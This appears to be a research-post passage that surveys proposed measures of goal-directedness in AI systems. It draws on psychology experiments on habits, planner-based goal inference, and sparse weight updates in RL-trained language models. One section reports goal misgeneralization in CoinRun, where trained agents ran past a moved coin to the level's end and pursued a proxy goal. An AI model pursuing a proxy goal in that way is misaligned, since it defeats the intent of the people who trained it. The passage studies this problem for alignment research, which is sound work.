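Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a ratio that uses random policies as its baseline, as Pattern's reply to Shimi had suggested:

G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | uniform sampling)

Reward sampling draws a reward function at random and then takes an optimal policy for it. Uniform sampling draws a policy at random from all possible policies. A ratio of 1 means the policy is no more typical of optimisation than of chance.

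In the two-state world, suppose each state gets its own random reward. The two rewards are almost never equal, so reward sampling produces "always go to A" half the time and "always go to B" the other half. Uniform sampling produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time. The two consistent policies therefore have a ratio of 2, and "always stay" and "always switch" have a ratio of 0.

This ratio measures whether a policy suits many rewards, not which goal it pursues. A version for a single goal would divide the chance that training for that goal produces the policy by the chance of drawing the policy at random. For the randomly started corridor learner described earlier, with state 4 as the goal, this gives 7.25 for RRRR, 1.25 for LLRR and 0.25 for LLLL.

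Xu and Rivera suggest also drawing a margin at random and accepting any policy whose expected reward is within that margin of the best, which gives credit to policies that fall short of the optimum. The measure then assumes a distribution over rewards and margins instead of a training minimum. They also propose a stricter version that draws sparse rewards, which are close to zero in all but a few places. They expect an optimal policy for such a reward to be far-sighted, since it often has to act many steps before it is rewarded.

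Counting all the rewards for which a policy is optimal is infeasible in most worlds, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to guess which method produced each one. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from reward sampling, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, in which every state had an action that stayed put. The most informative feature was how often the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that stayed put less and reached states with more exits were more likely to have come from reward sampling. This agrees with the earlier theoretical work they drew on, which showed that optimal policies tend to keep more options available.

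The method had little to detect in worlds without this structure. When Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities at random and computed optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards, no policy was optimal for more than three of the rewards, and the policies looked roughly evenly spread. This is unsurprising given Harwood and colleagues' result that every deterministic policy is optimal in an equal share of random worlds. If the policies are evenly spread, every policy has a ratio near 1, and the measure wrongly scores a perfect policy as no more goal-directed than a random one.

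The next test used Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then tried the classifiers on altered policies, with poor results:

- They changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed roughly the same.
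- They swapped every action for a different one while making sure that policies which had stayed in a state still did. The ratings again did not change.
- They took the states in which trained policies stayed put and replaced about half of those actions with moves elsewhere. The classifier that compared dense rewards with chance rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals.

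Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in the same state. They call the Taxi results inconclusive. These checks suggest that a classifier can separate its training groups without detecting goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera also applied the approach to a language model.

### A goal or a reflex

A system can be predictable without having a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. The paper gives each kind a prior probability of one half. If D is the average probability of the observed actions under the possible devices, and A is the average under the possible agents, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D).

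Each agent in their model takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Because this average covers every error rate, an agent that often errs can still be the best explanation of a policy, so the average replaces the training minimum.

The experiments used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its last action and to what was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so the lower score indicates the better explanation.

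| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The detour to the blue balloon is the most relevant result for focus. The system took almost twice as many steps as necessary, yet the odds favored the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon. A long, inefficient route can therefore provide more evidence of a goal than a short, optimal one. Random movement was fairly inconclusive, giving a probability of 0.92 that the system was a device.

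The method can fail when a system changes its goal. In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned to another before arriving. Explaining it as a device scored 64.49, while explaining it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored much worse, at 92.14, so this version of the measure would classify a purposeful system as a device. Orseau and colleagues correct this by allowing agents to switch goals occasionally, which lowers the agent explanation's score to 30.30.

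The two explanations are hard to separate in very simple worlds. For ten moves in the two-state world, starting in A, the method can compare an agent with a device that reacts to its current state. It favours the device by 77 to 1 for "always switch", favours the agent by only 20 to 11 for "always go to B", and gives an exact tie for "always stay". Orseau and colleagues say something similar about a thermostat, which can be described about equally briefly as a reactive device or as something that keeps the temperature close to a target. Avoidance is again a problem because, with only two actions, an ε near 1 describes an agent that reliably avoids its goal. "Always go to B" therefore supports the goals A and B equally.

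The comparison depends on which explanations one allows and how one weights them. Orseau and colleagues consider counting every computable rule as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. Every agent is then also a device, because a device can include a program that works out what the agent would do. The agent explanation can therefore never beat the device explanation by more than an amount set by the length of that added program. If one instead penalises devices for running time but does not penalise agents for planning time, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the prior weight of each goal to compensate.

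Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence also uses program length, but it asks how complicated a policy has to be to do as well as the system does. As Xu and Rivera restate it, the formula is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

K is the length in bits of the shortest description. U is a utility function, and M is a model of computation that determines how likely each possible world is. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π does. A system scores highly if there is a goal with a short description that only complicated policies could achieve as well as the system does.

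Under this measure, an agent gets almost no credit for maximizing one of Shah's contrived utility functions. Consider an agent that follows a random table of 1,000 left-or-right choices. A utility function that rewards exactly those choices requires a policy about 1,000 bits long, but describing the utility function also takes about 1,000 bits, so the difference is close to 0. Weak Go players still get some credit. If describing Go and the goal of winning took 2,000 bits, and every program that wins as often as a weak player were at least 10,000 bits long, that player would score at least 8,000. Instead of setting a training minimum, Kosoy assumes that program length is the right measure of difficulty.

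But program length ignores running time. A short program can play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, though no computer could finish the search. If the world consists only of Go against a known opponent, a program that matches AlphaGo or even a perfect player needs little more than a description of the game and an instruction to search, so Kosoy's measure would give both players scores near zero. The measure can give an unlimited score only where no program can do the necessary planning, as with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that considers every computable world. Finding the maximum over all goals and models of computation is also infeasible in practice.

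### Planners that stop searching early

None of these measures represents why a weak player is weak. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the quality of a planner's search separately from the amount of searching. The planner randomly draws a budget for the number of states it may explore, then searches for a route to its goal. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found and plans again from where that plan ends.

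Two settings control the planner's search budget and so represent persistence. With the usual settings, the planner explores 38 states on average. The quality of the search depends on its randomness and on the heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. An observer can run such planners for each possible goal and use Bayes' rule to infer which goal best explains the observed behaviour.

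A simplified version shows how this handles half-trained policies. Suppose a corridor planner looks one move ahead, has no heuristic, and picks its moves at random in advance for any state from which it can't reach the goal in one move. If its goal is state 4, it goes right in states 3 and 4 and has the policy LLRR with probability one in four. A planner with no budget has that policy with probability one in sixteen. If the goal is "state 1 or state 4", the one-move planner can reach it in one move from every state, so it always has the policy LLRR. The most likely explanation is therefore a one-move planner with the broader goal, which accounts for both left moves. Shimi's weighting by size had favoured state 4 alone.

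A planner with no budget can have any policy, just like a learner with no training. This isn't a problem here, because the observer compares how probable each policy is under each budget, rather than only checking whether it is possible.

The main test was a maze with locked doors, keys that each work only once, and three gems. In one run, the player used its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It had left behind two more keys that it needed, and could no longer reach any of the gems it was plausibly after. The method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still identified the blue gem as the goal, because short-sighted planners often make this mistake. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes random errors in acting rather than limits on planning, favoured the red gem. Its estimate stopped changing once the key was gone, because no action could then bring any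 goal closer.

Of these measures, this one comes closest to covering the case of the losing Go program. An observer can still infer what a player in a hopeless position is aiming at by modeling what a limited planner would have expected the player's moves to achieve. But this requires a good model of the planner, which would be hard to build for a program like AlphaGo.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer the goals in ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement. The correlation for inverse reinforcement learning was only 0.51, even though that method had access to the observed paths in advance. Eight people is a small sample, but the difference is large.

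On four planning tasks, the method ranked the true goal first in 67 to 91 per cent of cases after observing three quarters of a run. The table compares it with two versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The informed version used advance information about which states the observed paths would visit, which is impossible in real use.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planners | Inverse reinforcement learning | Informed version |
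|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did no better than guessing on two of the four tasks because it failed to find good policies for such large worlds. The informed version beat the limited planners on all four, so the planners' advantage is less in accuracy on typical runs than in using less computation and handling failure. In the maze, the planners needed 3.3 seconds of preparation, compared with about 55 minutes for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

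The inferences remained fairly accurate when the model of the planner was wrong. The method identified the true goal in 79 per cent of human runs in the maze and 73 per cent in the block task. Accuracy was lower, at 53 per cent in the maze, for planners that gave up much sooner than the modelled planner. When the real planner had a better heuristic than the modelled one, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent, presumably because better planners' actions reveal their goals more clearly.

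The model separates effort from skill in principle, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the persistence settings in advance instead of estimating them from behaviour. Their experiments therefore don't show that an observer can tell a lazy, skilful planner from a hard-working, clumsy one.

The original method also chooses from a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates possible goals from what the observer sees. For example, when someone stacks the letter i on the letter n, spelling "pink" becomes a possible goal. The newer method still models the system as a planner that computes only a limited amount at each step.

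This approach does not set a minimum amount of training. It assumes that the system is a planner with some goal, so it can show which goal is most likely but not whether the system has one. A stone rolling down a slope towards the blue gem would look like a planner that wants the gem, unless the observer also considers explanations without a goal, as Orseau and colleagues do.

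## Whether training on a goal makes a policy pursue it

Shimi held that any policy trained on a goal's reward aims at that goal as strongly as possible "by definition". This can't be false as a rule for using the word "focus". But he also accepted Dennett's account, on which a system has a goal if assuming that it has one predicts its behaviour, and no definition can guarantee that training produces such a system. The assumption is most useful in new situations, because in familiar ones a record of past behaviour predicts just as well. Shimi's earlier post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes Rohin Shah, who characterised goal-directed systems as ones whose behaviour in new circumstances can be predicted by working out what would best achieve some goal.

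### The bitter fruit

In his comments on the focus post, Shah called generalisation a key feature of goal-directedness. A policy generalises if it acts suitably for a goal in situations that its training did not include. Shah wrote in 2020 that policies from reinforcement learning were typically terrible at this, and that SARSA with a table of values isn't designed to generalise.

If a learner gets a reward of 1 for eating something sweet and keeps a table with a separate value for each kind of fruit, eating a strawberry raises the value for strawberries but doesn't change the value for raspberries, because nothing in the table records that the two fruits are alike. The learner's behavior when it first encounters a raspberry therefore depends only on its starting values.

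To generalise, a learner has to compute its values from features that different situations share. Shah noted that this doesn't require a neural network, since a weighted sum of hand-picked features also works. For example, a learner could estimate the value of a fruit by adding one weight if it is red and another if it is soft. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes the weight of every feature the fruit has by half the difference between the reward and the estimate. After the learner eats a red, soft fruit and earns 1, both weights are 0.5, so it values such fruit at 1. It values a red, hard fruit at 0.5, although it has never eaten one. If it then eats one and earns nothing, the weight for red drops to 0.25, which lowers its estimate for red, soft fruit to 0.75.

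A table learner doesn't need to generalise if it has experienced everything, and Shimi's suggestion of updating every value at least once would ensure that it has. Shah objected that real goal-directed systems would then count as less goal-directed for not knowing things they had no chance to learn. He imagined wanting to eat sweet things and trying an unknown fruit that turned out to be very bitter. The policies in the trained set already have experience of this fruit and would not eat it, so eating it counts as a departure from the goal.

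Yet tasting the fruit may have been the best choice. Suppose a sweet bite is worth 1 and a bitter one −1, the person can keep eating the fruit forever if it is sweet, and the discount factor is 0.9. A sweet fruit is then worth 10 in total and a bitter one −1, so tasting is worthwhile whenever the chance of sweetness is above one in eleven. A person who follows this rule will usually get a bitter fruit when that chance is low, and her focus will drop each time.

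Shimi called the example "spot on" but thought the person's focus could still be very high if such mistakes were rare enough. However, the number of mistakes depends on how much of the world is unfamiliar to her. If she moves to a country with a hundred fruits she doesn't know, half of them bitter, and tastes each one, she differs from the informed policies in half the states. She then scores 0.5 on the formula 1 − d/n, even though she wants sweet things as much as she did at home.

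Shimi's other reply was that the trained set could include model-based learners, which build a model of their environment and might generalise to some extent. This would help only if they could enter the set before meeting every fruit, which the update-once criterion forbids. He also conceded that focus probably misses part of what generalisation contributes. If so, a policy could have perfect focus and still do nothing to further the goal outside its training, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that trained policies aim maximally at their goal.

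### Scoring a policy by its worst environment

Michele Campolo's chain of states led Shimi to notice that his definition did not mention the environment, although every reinforcement learner needs one to train in. Joe Collman proposed a definition that does. Under it, a goal is a function that picks out a set of states in each environment, so "fetch bananas" refers to different states in different environments. The system's focus is 1 divided by its largest distance from the trained set in any environment.

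The four-state corridor shows the effect if one lets a coin mark the goal and the system can see where the coin is. A policy that always goes right is in the trained set when the coin is in state 4. When the coin is in state 1, the learner that starts from zero and breaks ties to the left produces only LLLL, so the same policy is at distance 4, the largest possible. On the formula 1 − d/n, its scores are 1 and 0, and its focus over the two environments is 0. A policy that heads for the coin scores 1 in both. (Collman's own formula divides by zero for this policy, as Shimi's did.)

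For the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess", Collman's family of environments would include one that has no bananas but has a chess position with checkmate in one move. His banana-fetcher ignores the chessboard there, so it no longer has perfect focus on the combined goal. The family would also expose policies that look maximally focused in one environment only because no learner there ever reaches the goal.

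A drawback of the proposal is that somebody has to choose the family of environments. If the score is the worst result, a system that is perfect in 999 environments and fails completely in one gets the same score as a system that fails completely in all thousand. A Go program that accepts only the standard board would no longer count as focused on winning at Go if the family included a smaller board. Averaging the results would reduce this problem, but somebody would then have to decide how much each environment counts. Each environment also needs its own trained set, and Shimi already considered even one such set infeasible to compute in full.

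The bitter fruit also becomes a bigger problem. Collman compared the system in each environment with learners trained in that environment, so a system that is new to an environment competes with learners that already know it. The worst-case rule then counts only the environment where the system's ignorance hurts it most. It would be fairer to train the learners in some environments of the family and compare them with the system in the others. The score would then depend on how well the chosen learners generalise, so they would need the ability that Shah found missing.

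### Devaluing a reward to test for a goal

Psychologists separate acting for a goal from repeating what training has instilled, and they have an experimental test for the difference. They call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on knowing what an action leads to and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. They call it a habit if a stimulus triggers it regardless of the outcome's value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard test, outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats:

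1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food less attractive. They let the rat eat its fill, or they use lithium chloride to make it feel sick after eating the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count its presses.

The rat gets no food in the last step because it could otherwise learn from the food that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. To press less from the start, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

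After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. This finding, which goes back to work by Adams and Dickinson, raises a problem for focus that changing the training minimum would not solve. Food rewards shaped the lever pressing of both groups, so both policies are in the trained set for getting pellets. Any minimum that admits the moderately trained rats also admits the heavily trained ones, even though, by the psychologists' test, the extra training stopped their behaviour from being goal-directed.

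An animal's performance in training also doesn't show whether it is pursuing the goal. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes five rats that worked for sucrose and five for grain pellets. The two groups pressed similarly during training, but only the sucrose group became insensitive to devaluation of the reward. The groups were very small, but the example shows that two policies can look alike until the value of the reward changes.

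### Failed attempts to create habits in people

If practice turns actions into habits, experiments should be able to show this in people. Only one published experiment had done so when de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts they had made between 2011 and 2016. In the simplest, students pressed a foot pedal to prevent a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so one signal no longer mattered. Responses to that signal fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the signal that still mattered, and the amount of practice did not reliably change this pattern.

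| Task | Participants | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses in one day | about 8,600 presses in three days |
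| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | one day | three days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training produces stronger habits. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. The two snack experiments copied the earlier study that had found the effect in only 31 participants. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports another failure to find the effect and notes that even the animal result does not always replicate. In that study, repetition did make people describe their responses as more automatic. The paper also suggests that measurable habits may need weeks or months of repetition, which these experiments can't rule out.

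Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of training length. But most participants in both groups kept working for the snack after eating their fill of it. Both teams concluded that a single day of training had already created habits, so longer training could add little. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that the devaluation had failed. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, and they might have wanted the snack for later.

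To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with money. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. This time a majority clearly adjusted their behaviour: 31 of the 55 students with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days. Behaviour was therefore more flexible after more practice, the opposite of what one would expect if practice built habits. Students who disliked the devalued picture more also changed their behaviour more (correlation 0.32). The equivalent correlations in the two earlier teams' data were 0.20 and 0.28.

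The correlations are modest, so a failed devaluation probably doesn't explain everyone who kept pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted that all the students would form a single goal-directed group, but their analysis found two. Still, their results make it hard to maintain that one day of training creates full-strength habits. They also show that an experimenter can't tell from the test alone whether someone who keeps pressing is acting out of habit or still wants the reward. The experimenter has to know independently what that person wants.

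Even when the person and the training stay the same, whether behaviour counts as goal-directed can also depend on how much time there is to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond very quickly, but the same people acted for the goal when they had longer to prepare.

### Stored values and models of the world

A standard textbook compares habits to model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based reinforcement learning. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* takes this comparison as a possible definition of goal-directedness. A model-free learner learns only from direct experience and usually keeps only its values or its policy. A model-based learner also builds a model of how its environment responds and learns from simulated experience in that model.

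The lever experiment shows why. If eating a pellet gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a model-free learner finishes training valuing eating at 1 and pressing at 0.9. Sickness then lowers the value of eating to 0, but the learner updates the value of pressing only after a press. That value is still 0.9 when the learner returns to the lever, so it starts pressing as before. If presses produce pellets again, each press moves the value towards 0.9 × 0 = 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, the value is 0.45 after one press and 0.225 after two. A model-based learner knows that pressing leads to a pellet, so it can work out before touching the lever that pressing is now worth 0.

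Lever presses that bring nothing also lower the stored value of pressing, but they lower it equally in animals that never felt sick, so experimenters use a comparison group. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the model-free pattern in rats. Some rats received lithium chloride, which put them off their sucrose pellets, and others received harmless saline. While the levers delivered nothing, both groups pressed about as much. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had received lithium chloride pressed less than the others, which showed that they had kept a habit but that further experience could change it.

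An example of Shah's with two tic-tac-toe programs drew Shimi to the comparison with model-based and model-free learning. One program searches through the continuations to find the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a table. They play identically, but the searching program seems more goal-directed. Shimi saw that the match was imperfect. A table filled in by hand involves no learning, and it felt forced to him to say that Shah's twitching robot acts from habit, since habits at least suit the environment in which they formed.

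In reply, Shah agreed that model-based learners are typically goal-directed but thought that powerful model-free ones usually are too. He cited AlphaZero with its search switched off, OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. A program that gets out of mazes by always following the right-hand wall also seemed to him at least somewhat goal-directed, even though it has no model of the maze. He agreed that a model-based system is less goal-directed if it never updates its model when its environment changes. He regarded goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum.

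These examples count against making a model the criterion. The wall-follower has a rule that works in many mazes, so it would do well on Collman's test if the family contained only mazes where that rule works. But it does not respond to the value of the exit. If somebody put a trap there, the program would walk into it by the same route, just as a heavily trained rat presses a lever for pellets it no longer wants. A policy can therefore adapt to changes in the route to a goal without adapting to changes in the goal's value, and a test that varies only one of them will not detect the difference.

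### Learning a different goal from the same rewards

Training can also produce a policy that stays skilful in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) studied this with games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates varied levels to encourage robust learning. In one game, CoinRun, the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

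This differs from a table's failure to generalise. In the corridor with a visible coin, a table needs a separate entry for each combination of the learner's position and the coin's. If the coin is always in state 4 during training, the entries for a coin in state 1 keep their starting values. With the coin in state 1, a learner that breaks ties to the left goes straight to it and one that breaks ties to the right walks away from it, but training influences neither result. A neural network shares its parameters across levels, so training does affect what it does when the coin moves.

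The CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, so they are in the trained set for that goal and count as maximally focused on it. Because the coin was at the end of the level, they are also in the trained set for reaching the end. Longer training on such levels can't favour one goal over the other, because both earn the same rewards. Requiring a minimum amount of training, however high, would therefore not exclude policies that pursue the wrong goal.

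Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training reduced the problem. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in 5 per cent of levels, and running to the end always misses it in those levels, an agent that runs to the end collects only 95 per cent of the coins, so the reward favours going for the coin. Collman's family of environments can therefore be used for training as well as testing, although it can't separate two goals that coincide in every environment it contains.

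The reward was also consistent with many stranger goals, such as reaching the coin if it is at the end of the level and standing still otherwise. The agents tended towards a simple feature of the levels instead, so the outcome depended on what the network learns easily as well as on the reward. The agents may not even have acquired a single goal each. Each had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two learned different substitutes for the true goal. Someone who predicted the actor's behavior from the critic's estimates could therefore be wrong.

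### Whether the policy would have been different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that doesn't require a performance score. Under this test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in how its actions affect the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different price if its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

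Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. These probabilities swap if either the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 or the mouse slips with probability 0.75, so a mouse that wants cheese should then choose left. If both changes occur together, it should choose right again. A mouse that merely likes going right would choose right in all four cases.

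Kenton and colleagues' test requires that the mouse know about the change. They distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. For a mouse that learns over many rounds, the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese in every round and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Changing them in only a single later round isn't a valid test, because the mouse had no chance to adapt. The same condition answers Shah's objection about the bitter fruit. The person who bit into it would have left it alone if she had known how it tasted, so her mistake doesn't count against her being goal-directed.

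Kenton and colleagues contrast their test with the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks for the explanation that best compresses a system's behaviour. If the system makes a single choice between two options, no explanation is much shorter than a plain statement of the choice. Compression is also based only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent. A test that changes the world avoids both problems, but it requires being able to run such experiments or at least having good reason to believe what their results would be.

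Most trained policies fail the test on their own. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore passes only when combined with the process that created it. Likewise, a reinforcement learner would end up with a different policy after training in a different world, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it stays the same even if its actions begin to have different effects. Gordon Seidoh Worley had argued similarly in a comment on Shimi's post that the feedback keeping such a system on target lies outside it, so the real agent is the system plus the researchers who run it. Shimi replied that he and his colleagues distinguish systems by whether their directedness comes from the system itself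 or from whatever shaped it.

Applying the test to the training process is an alternative to requiring a minimum amount of training. One can train a corridor learner as before, with state 4 as the goal, and train an identical learner in a corridor where "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. The number of states in which the two policies differ shows how much the consequences of actions have shaped the policy.

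| Sweeps | Ties to the left: normal and exchanged | Ties to the right: normal and exchanged | States that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LLLL, LLLL | RRRR, RRRR | 0 |
| 1 | LLRR, LLLL | RRRR, RRLL | 2 |
| 2 | LRRR, LLLL | RRRR, RLLL | 3 |
| 3 | RRRR, LLLL | RRRR, LLLL | 4 |

An untrained policy gets 0 even if it happens to be the best one. The number then rises gradually with training, so nobody has to decide how much training is enough. The tie rule, which determined whether LLRR belonged to the trained set, doesn't affect the number. Shah's learner that outputs a fixed policy gets 0 however many updates it receives, because it would have output the same policy in either corridor.

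The test also differs from a test of competence, because a policy can pass it while choosing the worse action. In an earlier example, an unlucky learner tried actions *a* and *b* once each, saw only the worse one, *b*, succeed, and therefore always chose *b*. If the two actions had exchanged their effects and chance had otherwise worked out the same way, the learner would have seen only *a* succeed and would have chosen *a*. Its policy therefore depends fully on the consequences it observed.

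A test has to vary what the system is rewarded for, as devaluation does with rats, as well as what its actions do. In the two-state world, the learner whose starting values favour A goes to A after one sweep, although B is the goal. If "stay" and "switch" exchange their effects, it takes the opposite action in each state and still goes to A, so it adapts while avoiding the goal. Moving the reward from B to A reveals the problem, because the learner's policy after one sweep stays the same. After two sweeps, the learner goes wherever the reward is. The policy also has to change in the right direction, since a learner that reliably avoids rewards would respond to moving them too.

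The test also gives up something that Shimi wanted, a score that depends only on what a system does. With ties to the right, RRRR appears in every row of the table, and the number beside it ranges from 0 to 4. To apply the test through retraining, one needs access to the learning process that produced the policy. For a finished policy of unknown origin, one can only change its circumstances and see whether it adapts without further training. The two ways of adapting come apart in several of the cases above:

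| System | Change | Adapts without further training | Adapts through retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | Wider pipe | No | No |
| Thermostat | Heater becomes a cooler | No | Only through its designers |
| Shah's learner with a fixed policy | Different effects of actions | No | No |
| Table of values after training | Different effects of actions | No | Yes |
| Rats with a habit | Food loses its value | No | Yes |
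| Moderately trained rats | Food loses its value | Yes | Not needed |
| CoinRun agents | Coin moves | Often not | Better with varied levels |
| Wall-following program | New maze of the same kind | Yes | Not needed |
| Wall-following program | Trap at the exit | No | No |
| Person who likes sweet things | Fruit is bitter | Yes, once she knows | Not needed |

Shimi's premise can support a claim about retraining. If training has gone far enough for the reward to matter, the reward shaped the policy's actions, and the policy would have been different without it. It doesn't follow that the policy will pursue the goal once training is over. For example, a rat with a habit learned to press a lever because pressing produced food, but the test indicates that it isn't pressing to get food.

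The two columns are not always easy to separate, because some systems learn all the time. A person who tastes a bitter fruit and never touches it again has learned from one experience, and so has a table learner that corrects one entry. But the person can also refuse the fruit in a pie, or refuse it because a friend has warned her, while the table learner has to learn each of these cases separately.

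The Go program that loses to a stronger opponent also fits neither category neatly. AlphaGo chooses its moves by combining trained networks with a search through possible continuations. The networks stay fixed until someone retrains them, but the search works out the consequences of moves afresh in each position. If a different move led to a better position within the search's reach, AlphaGo would tend to play it, even in a game it is going to lose.

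## What the criteria say about today's language models and agents

A language model fits Shimi's definitions if we treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. The goal of solving a mathematics problem is the set of texts that end in the right answer. No table could hold all these states, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 34 tokens, about half the number of legal positions in Go.

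Shimi's suggestion that a learner update every value at least once also can't be applied to many of these models, because they learn without estimating values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, they get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

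One could instead require training to change the model's behaviour in every state, but Joe Collman's objection to indirect updates applies. All the model's probabilities depend on the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers), so a single training step can come close to meeting this requirement.

### Counting weights instead of values

The nearest counterpart to Shimi's suggestion is that training should change every weight at least once. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by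 no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a tolerance that depends on the size of the weight, as the precision of the number format does. It found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

Much of this comes from rounding. During training, the computer keeps a precise copy of each weight and uses a coarser copy to compute the model's answers. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in the coarse copy. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to change the coarse copy. A typical step moves it by about 0.000003, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99 per cent of the coarse weights stayed the same from one step to the next,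 even though about 99 per cent of the weights received a signal to change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) also attributes the effect to tiny updates and rounding.

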